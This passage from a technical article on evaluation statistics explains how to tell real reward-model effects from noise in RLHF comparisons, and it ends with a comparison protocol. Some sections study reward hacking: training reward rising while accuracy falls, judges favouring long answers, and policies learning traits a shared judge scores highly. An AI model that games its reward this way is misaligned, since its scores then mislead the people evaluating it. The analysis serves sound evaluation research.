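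Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove answer noise, even though this may take less compute than averaging repeated answers. At zero temperature, a policy always gives its most likely answer. On a true-or-false test, a question it gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one it gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance due to the choice of questions, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce.

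### Three points on AIME

In the Nemotron-Cascade comparison, the policy trained with the largest reward model scored about three points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest, with both near 50%. With one answer per problem, each score would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a three-point difference would be indistinguishable from noise. Nvidia's researchers used 64 answers per problem for AIME, which reduces the noise from answer sampling in the difference to about 1.1 points.

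The three-point difference is therefore probably real on those 30 problems. It is less certain that the policy is better at competition maths in general, because another 30 problems might have favoured the other policy. This question noise has to be estimated. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang found that the question noise between different finished models was typically less than half the answer noise from single attempts. It was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on software repair. On AIME at 50% accuracy, ratios of one half and one sixth would imply question noise of 4.1 and 1.5 points. A ratio of one third gives question noise of 2.9 points and a total standard error of 3.1, so the observed difference is about one standard error.

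Combining three years of AIME would add enough problems to cut the standard error from 3.1 to 1.8 points, whereas sampling still more answers per problem would hardly reduce it.

When an early reinforcement learning stage lowered Rufus-Air's scores by 2.8 points on AIME 2025 and 2.6 on AIME 2026, Chang and colleagues likewise dismissed both drops as less than one problem's worth. They had also tested the SFT model repeatedly under the same conditions, with eight answers per problem, and seen AIME 2025 scores 4.6 points apart. Still, a drop smaller than one problem isn't automatically noise when the score averages many answers. A slight decline on most of the 30 problems would be better evidence of harm than a large decline on one.

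Answer noise would give the difference between two such runs a standard error of at most 2.6 points, so the gap of 4.6 points is on the large side. Hardware and software may also contribute to results like this. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024. Changing the evaluation software moved one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7. A fair comparison of two policies therefore requires the same hardware, software, temperature and length limit.

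Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on AIME 2024. The standard deviation of a score from 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure must describe something else, perhaps the full range. But they are right that one run is too few, and they recommend at least ten.

One study used ten runs to retest several small models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other maths tests. In the retest, the best OpenRS model on AIME 2024 beat its starting model by 2.6 points, or 0.9 standard errors when counting only answer noise. Another model, DeepScaleR, gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, both more than three standard errors.

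### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

Researchers usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that two equally good policies would pass only 5% of the time. A real difference of exactly that size would still fail the test half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of detection, known as 80% power, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors. With one answer per question, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest detectable difference as

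$$\delta = 2.80\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right.

The table applies this formula to six benchmarks. By Wang's rule, a disagreement rate of 25% is typical of two models near 50% accuracy. A rate of 10% suits closely related policies or scores near 90%. The last column also starts from 25% disagreement, but it averages 64 answers per question and sets question noise at one third of the answer noise from single attempts.

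| Benchmark | Questions | One answer, 10% disagree | One answer, 25% disagree | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| IFEval | 541 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 16.2 | 25.6 | 8.6 |

The LiveCodeBench figure is for the full release that Chang and colleagues describe. Developers often test on only the newest problems, and testing on a quarter of the set doubles the smallest detectable difference.

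By this standard, the changes of about 10 points on LiveCodeBench and 20 on IFEval after RLHF in Nemotron-Cascade are far too large to be noise. The 3.5-point gain on AIME 2025 could be noise, even with 64 answers per problem.

A result of "no difference" is stronger evidence on a large test than on a small one. On MMLU, a large test, RLHF changed the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model's score by 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.3, so a true gain of more than one point is unlikely. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* points out that finding no significant difference on 200 questions establishes very little.

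Small benchmarks also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true gain is 1.4 standard errors, half the smallest detectable difference, the test will detect it about 29% of the time. The measured gain must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, which is 1.4 times the true gain. Papers that highlight only their significant gains will tend to overstate them.

Even large benchmarks can fail to reliably detect small differences between models. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but among the top ten models in Kotawala's analysis, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. On HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. One standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so the gap was significant at the 0.05 level under only one of them. Reliably detecting a gap that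 small would take about twice as many questions.

Researchers planning a comparison can also miscalculate how many questions they need. If two models score 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.3, the correct number is 1,028, but a tempting shortcut that Kotawala describes gives 515. The shortcut takes the result of a common calculator for unpaired tests and multiplies it by one minus the correlation.

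### When the usual error bars are too narrow

The formulas above assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating results with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and they missed it more often on smaller tests.

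The usual 95% interval fails most visibly near the top of the scale. If a policy solves 27 of 30 AIME problems, the interval runs from 79% to an impossible 101%. If it solves all 30, the interval has no width, as if the score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy reasonably compatible with the observed score. The Wilson interval is 74% to 97% for 27 correct answers and 89% to 100% for 30. For paired comparisons on small tests, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the correlation between the two models.

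The usual error bars are also too narrow when questions come in related groups. In reading comprehension tests, several questions often share a passage, and a policy that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, one such test. Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as groups, which raised the number of undetectable gaps between neighbouring models from four of the nine to six.

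### Win rates from a judge

Win rates have the same kind of sampling noise. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, Rufus-Air's gains after RLHF have unpaired standard errors of about 2.2 points on hard prompts and 4.4 on creative writing. The gains were 6.0 and 14.4 points, or about 2.8 and 3.3 standard errors, so both are probably real. Wang's rule might make the evidence for them look even stronger, but Wang tested it only on benchmarks with right and wrong answers.

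The judge adds errors of its own, some of them random. It may prefer A on one occasion and B on the next, or change its mind when the answers swap places. The standard error already includes this variation if researchers calculate it from the judge's actual verdicts. But random mistakes also shrink the measured difference. If a judge reverses the correct verdict 10% of the time, a true win rate of $w$ appears as

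$$0.9\,w + 0.1\,(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8\,w$$

The judge's mistakes can make a true difference of 10 points between two policies appear as 8. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces these mistakes, as does showing the answers in both orders.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with because they don't shrink with more prompts or more verdicts. If the judge favors long answers, a larger test only measures that bias more precisely. Some benchmarks try to remove this bias statistically. The version of AlpacaEval 2 that Ivison and colleagues used estimates how much an answer's length influences the judge, then predicts what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is 0.41 on the log-odds scale used for this adjustment. If its longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win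 rate of about 53%. Style control on Arena-Hard works similarly.

The style-control adjustment is an estimate, and its error adds to the uncertainty. It also can't correct for features that the statistical model leaves out, such as a flattering tone. The adjustment can even reverse a conclusion. In Nemotron-Cascade, the plain Arena-Hard score rose with reward shaping, while the style-controlled score fell. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but even a much larger set of prompts would not show which score better reflects what users want.

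### Testing many benchmarks at once

Most studies of reward models report many benchmarks, which makes it more likely that some difference will be significant by chance. Ivison and colleagues used 11. If two policies were equally good and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level. Four reward models give six pairs of policies, or 66 comparisons across the 11 benchmarks, and about three of those would be significant by chance.

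The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 11 benchmarks, a p-value must fall below 0.0045, so a difference must exceed 2.84 standard errors instead of 1.96. This lowers power, and each benchmark would need about 70% more questions to keep it at 80%.

Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false positives but is designed to limit them to 5% of the differences declared significant, on average. This suits a researcher screening many reward models who will retest the promising ones.

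Comparing the best policy with the worst creates the same problem, even on a single benchmark. On 200 GSM8K questions, the highest and lowest scores of four equally good policies would typically differ by about 5 points. The four Tülu 2 policies scored between 51.0 and 58.0, a 7-point spread that is only slightly larger than chance would produce.

Averaging over benchmarks reduces noise, but a single small test can still make the average noisy. GSM8K makes up a twelfth of the Tülu 2 average, so its paired standard error of 3.5 points alone adds 0.3 points of noise. The larger UltraFeedback reward model raised the average by 0.6 points, which is at most about two standard errors, and fewer once noise from the other ten benchmarks is included.

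Choosing a few suitable benchmarks before training avoids some of these difficulties. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025), which studied pretraining data rather than RLHF, compared benchmarks by the ratio of the spread in scores between models to the fluctuation in one model's score over its last training checkpoints. This ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often two small models ranked in the same order as two large ones, while neither spread nor fluctuation predicted this well alone. A benchmark can therefore be precise and still be a poor choice. MMLU can detect differences of about a point, but that is little use for choosing a reward model if all the candidates leave MMLU unchanged.

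Small differences on several benchmarks can also be significant together when none is significant alone. Wang suggests dividing each benchmark's difference by its standard error to get a z-score, then adding the z-scores and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. Five independent benchmarks that each show a gain of one standard error have a combined z-score of 2.2, which is significant.

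Combining several results to show that a small difference is larger than noise works only if researchers include every benchmark they ran and the results are independent. All three Nemotron-Cascade models gained about three points on GPQA Diamond after RLHF, but these results aren't fully independent because the models answered the same 198 questions. Their agreement reduces the noise from random variation in the models' answers, but leaves much of the noise from the choice of questions.

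## When can a difference be credited to the reward model?

Two policies can differ by far more than sampling noise for reasons unrelated to their reward models. One may have had a luckier training run, more tuning or more freedom to move away from its starting point. Reinforcement learning raises some models' maths scores even when the reward is random. Testing the finished policies further can't rule out most of these causes, so researchers have to plan for them before training.

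### What a seed changes

Every training run depends on random choices, which software generates from a number called the seed. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find items on a screen, the seed determines which 8,000 prompts GRPO uses, their order and which answers the policy samples. The effects of these choices can build up because each update changes the policy that writes the next answers. With only one run per reward model, the scores can't be used to separate the reward model's effect from the seed's.

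Several recent papers repeated a run three times to measure how much the results varied. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) did so for maths, *QLPO* (2026) for training that shortens answers, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) for contest programming, *MLToolBench* (2026) for agents that develop machine-learning systems, and *PRIOR* (2026) for questions about images.

| Source | Policy size | Score | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
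|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5B and 7B | Average of six maths tests | 0.4–0.6 |
| *QLPO* | 3B and 7B | Average of five tests | 0.4–0.7 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | Hard LiveCodeBench problems | Below 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B | Hard LiveCodeBench problems | 0.7–1.0 |
| *MLToolBench* | 35B | Agent tasks | 1.0 |
| *PRIOR* | 7B | Five tests pooled | 0.2 and 1.1 |
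| *PRIOR* | 7B | Single tests, for one of two starting models | 0.8–3.4 |

Averages over several tests mostly vary by about half a point to a point from run to run, and scores on single tests can vary by several points, which is enough to change which method scores higher. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant of it on AIME. In the main experiment the variant led 8.6 to 7.6, but with two other seeds plain GRPO led 8.4 to 8.3 and 8.7 to 8.2. Averaged over all three seeds, the variant's lead shrinks from 1.0 point to 0.1.

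These papers mostly used automatic checks as the reward, and repeated runs against a learned reward model are harder to find. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) reports three such runs for image editing, with little variation between them. For language models, the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues gives a hint of how much scores vary by chance. Two of their reward models with the same listed recipe produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. All nine well-matched reward models produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. If chance alone gave scores a standard deviation of 0.4 points, nine runs would typically span a range that wide. The differences within the plateau in their results may therefore be due entirely to chance.

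That pair of policies also shows that reward models vary with their own training seeds. Repeating the policy's training is enough to support a claim that one particular reward model is better than another, but researchers who claim that 70-billion-parameter reward models are better than 13-billion-parameter ones should train several of each.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between repeated runs tested on the same questions, and $m$ the number of runs per reward model. The standard error of the difference between the two average scores is

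$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m} + q^2}$$

where $q$ is the question noise from the previous section. More runs shrink the first term but not the second, because every policy answers the same questions.

Ignoring $q$, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ requires

$$m = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per reward model. Rounded up, this gives:

| Spread between runs ($\sigma$) | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
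|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 142 | 36 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 393 | 99 | 44 | 16 |

The formula treats $\sigma$ as known. Researchers who estimate it from the same runs need one or two more runs per reward model, and they can't estimate it from a single run. Even three runs give an imprecise estimate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy spanned 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4, but the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7.

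With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and one run each, the difference in score between two equally good reward models has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the larger reward model's 0.6-point advantage for Tülu 2 could easily be due to chance. The three-point AIME gain in Nemotron-Cascade could just as easily be due to chance if each policy came from a single run, since a standard deviation of 3 points on one test would give a standard error of 4.2.

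Using the same seeds for both reward models may make it easier to credit a difference to the reward model, because both policies then see the same prompts in the same order. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the smaller model with three shared seeds. Those gains vary much less than the spread of each method's scores would suggest. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, sharing seeds had no such benefit, perhaps because the two policies soon wrote different answers and the runs became less similar.

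### The best of many checkpoints

Developers save a policy many times during training and often try several settings. If they report only the best score, they also report the luckiest one. Suppose every checkpoint is equally good, with a true score of 60, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will on average be:

| Scores to choose from | Average of the best |
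|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 60.6 |
| 5 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.5 |
| 20 | 61.9 |

A reward model with 20 chances would appear 0.7 points better than an equally good one with five. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, which reduces the bias. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the excess over 60 shrinks by about 30%.

This bias affects the PPO results of Malik and colleagues, who describe their best policy as outperforming the comparable DPO model. That policy was the best of 17, each already the best of several checkpoints, so its lead of 0.4 points means little. Their finding about mismatched reward models is more reliable. They ran an extra round of training with those reward models, using a weaker KL penalty, and the policies still fell several points short, even though extra attempts can only raise a best score.

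Giving each reward model the same number of attempts removes most, but not all, of the unfair advantage from selecting the best checkpoint. With ten attempts each, a reward model whose checkpoint scores have a standard deviation of 2 points gains 3.1 points from selection, while one with a standard deviation of 1 point gains 1.5.

To avoid this, researchers choose the checkpoint on a separate validation set and report its score on the test set, where its lucky guesses won't repeat. The runs being compared still need equal tuning, because some checkpoints really are better than others, and a longer search will find better ones whatever the reward model.

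The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of reward model. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a small language model. For one agent, choosing the checkpoint with the best proxy score instead of the final one raised results on all five benchmark groups by 1.4 to 3.2 points. *MLToolBench* avoids this issue by fixing the stopping point in advance and testing only the final checkpoint of each run.

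The training reward is a poor basis for choosing checkpoints. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning on a small budget, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Equal KL and equal length

Two reward models can push the policy with different strength even under identical settings. If one model's scores are spread twice as widely as the other's, a KL penalty of 0.05 restrains the policy only as much as a penalty of 0.025 would with the other model, so the policy moves further from its starting point in the same number of steps. GRPO removes most of this difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but two runs can still drift at different speeds.

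Comparing runs at different KL divergences from the initial policy can make equally good reward models look different. On the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted, if two reward models both have $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, but one run has reached a KL of 1 and the other a KL of 7, their gains in true quality are 1.00 and 1.36. The second reward model looks 36% better only because its policy has moved further.

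To compare at equal KL, researchers save checkpoints throughout both runs and measure each one's KL divergence from the starting policy on the same held-out prompts. They then plot benchmark scores against KL and compare the two curves at the same KL. This shows which reward model gives better guidance for a given amount of change, but not which one produces the better final policy, because a more reliable reward model may allow the policy to move further before quality declines. A full report therefore also includes each reward model's best validated checkpoint.

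Answer length needs the same treatment, and it varies even between runs of the same recipe. In *QLPO*, three GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 68.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, but their average answer length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. A difference of that size could affect a judge's verdict or how many answers reach a length limit.

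A length penalty during training only partly limits length differences between policies. Lai and colleagues gave an answer the lowest reward if it exceeded the reference answer's length by more than a set margin, which ranged from 40% to 60% depending on the reference's length. Two policies could obey this rule and still differ considerably in length. On chat benchmarks, researchers can check the win rate on prompts where the two answers are about equally long. On AIME, they can repeat the test with a much higher token limit. If the lead disappears at the higher limit, the better policy was finishing more of its answers, not solving harder problems.

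### Gains from rewards that carry no information

All of these controls assume that the reward is what improves the policy. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this can be false. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

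| Which answers earn a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | +27.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | +21.4 |
| Any answer with a filled-in answer box | +13.8 |

Random rewards also added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards clearly did better, and the substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Random and wrong rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

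Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of answers before training, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about 10 points, or half of the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training.

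A random reward favours neither code nor prose, so any consistent shift towards one must come from something else. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule in GRPO and PPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most often. When the researchers removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

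### Contamination and other explanations

Other researchers suspected that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated calculations and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to training that activates memorised answers.

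However, memorisation can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo saved at different points in its original training. With random rewards, one version's score rose by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Most of that gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Versions from slightly later in training gained much less, and the worst of them lost an average of 11.8 points.

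*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model being trained, since a more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But when Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo on the same answers with the same random rewards, one gained 13.7 points and the other 2.9. The prompt also mattered. When random tokens replaced each question but the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, a run could still rise from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

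The starting model's score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a properly prompted starting model. Shao's group found in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt alone could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved. The effect also has limits that matter for RLHF. Shao and colleagues found that almost all rewards produced little improvement in models that had already been through reinforcement learning, as many policies in reward model comparisons have. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic puzzle. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a small-scale setting,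 random rewards severely damaged a model's abilities when the prompts covered a broad range, as they normally do in RLHF.

### A control run for RLHF

Whatever the cause, these experiments suggest using the same training with an uninformative reward as a control. Any gain beyond the control's is what the information in the reward added. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with an uninformative reward and 29.1 with an informative one, so the information added 7.7 points. A before-and-after comparison would have credited the reward with all 29.1.

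A convenient way to make an uninformative reward for RLHF is to shuffle the reward model's scores. The reward model scores a group of answers to the same prompt as usual, and the software then randomly reassigns those scores among the answers. Unlike coin-toss rewards, the shuffled scores keep the original average and spread, so the updates start out at a realistic size, but the scores no longer indicate which answer is better. Any length penalty or language rule should still apply to the answer it was meant for, because the control is meant to remove only the information in the reward model's scores. The control needs several seeds, since Mao and colleagues' eight runs ended so far apart.

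One of the reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately degraded comes close to such a control. Its accuracy was near chance, and training with it barely changed the policy's score, so the gains with good reward models probably came from the preferences those models had learned. No similar run exists for the ten-point coding gain in Nemotron-Cascade.

When researchers compare two reward models directly, any gain that training would produce even with an uninformative reward cancels out of the difference. A control run with shuffled scores is still useful because it shows whether the benchmark responds to reward quality at all. If shuffled scores do as well as real ones, a tie between two reward models is not evidence about their quality. Repeating the comparison on a policy from another model family is a further safeguard. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model changes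 with the starting policy, and Shao and colleagues recommend testing any new reward on several model families because Qwen models improve so easily.

### When the judge shares the reward model's taste

On judge-scored benchmarks, a policy may win because the judge and the reward model give high scores to the same traits. This is likely if the judge supplied the preference labels, as GPT-4 did in the Tülu 2 experiments, or if the two come from the same model family. Repeated runs and control runs don't rule this out, because the policy really has learned to produce what the judge scores highly.

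A second judge can show how much of a policy's win rate comes from the judge sharing its labeller's preferences. Suppose reward model A learned from one language model's preferences and reward model B from another's, and each language model then judges the two policies. If policy A wins 60% of comparisons when its own labeller judges but only 46% when the other does, the average of 53% is a fairer estimate of its win rate. The 7-point gap between each result and the average is the effect of shared preferences, provided that both judges favour their own side equally.

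Two judges can still share a bias toward long or heavily formatted answers. Style control and comparing answers of similar length each remove some of this bias. Human votes are the best check on a language model's preferences, although people also favor formatting. Detecting a small lead takes many votes, about 2,200 for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 53% from 50%.

### Correlations from a handful of reward models

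Studies that ask which property of a reward model predicts a good policy have a different problem. Their sample size is the number of reward models, however many questions each policy answers. The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ comes from a formula by the statistician Ronald Fisher. With $n$ reward models, it first converts $r$ to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

then adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts both ends back with $r = \tanh z$.

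| Correlation | Reward models | $r$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align: label accuracy and RLHF results | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| R-Align: fidelity and RLHF results | 7 | 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| PPE: human-vote accuracy and Arena results | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPO, well-matched models | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

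Lai and colleagues don't say how many reward models their correlations are based on. Their results list six, or seven counting RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. With so few models, the weak correlation for label accuracy is compatible with a true relation anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

The two R-Align correlations involve the same seven policies, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't settle whether fidelity predicts better. Williams's test, which accounts for the shared policies, gives p-values between 0.03 and 0.07 for the seven reward models on each of the three benchmarks, so the evidence for fidelity's advantage is only suggestive.

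Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Fisher's formula assumes that the reward models are independent, but R-Align includes three versions each of two Qwen models, and many of the 113 reward models in Malik and colleagues' study differ only in training settings. If the true correlation is 0.6, a study needs about 20 independent reward models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

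### A protocol for comparing two reward models

1. Before training, state whether the claim is about two particular reward models or two recipes, and name the main benchmarks and the smallest difference that would matter. For recipes, train several reward models of each kind.
2. Use the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm and number of steps. Put the two reward models' scores on the same scale, and allow each the same number of tuning attempts.
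3. Train at least three policies per reward model, with the same seeds for both, and use the spread to decide whether to run more.
4. Run the same training with shuffled scores, also with several seeds.
5. Choose checkpoints on validation questions, then test each chosen policy once on the final benchmarks. Report the average over seeds, not the best seed.
6. Record KL divergence, answer length and the share of unfinished answers. Compare the policies at equal KL and equal length as well as at their best checkpoints.
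7. For chat, use a second judge from a family that supplied neither the labels nor the reward model. Collect human votes if the judges disagree.
8. Repeat the comparison on a policy from another model family.

Training two policies against two reward models and a shuffled control, with three seeds for each combination, takes 18 runs. A developer who can run only six should use three seeds for each reward model with the policy they intend to release, and limit the claim to that policy. Steps 5 to 7 require no further training, so even a small study can include them.
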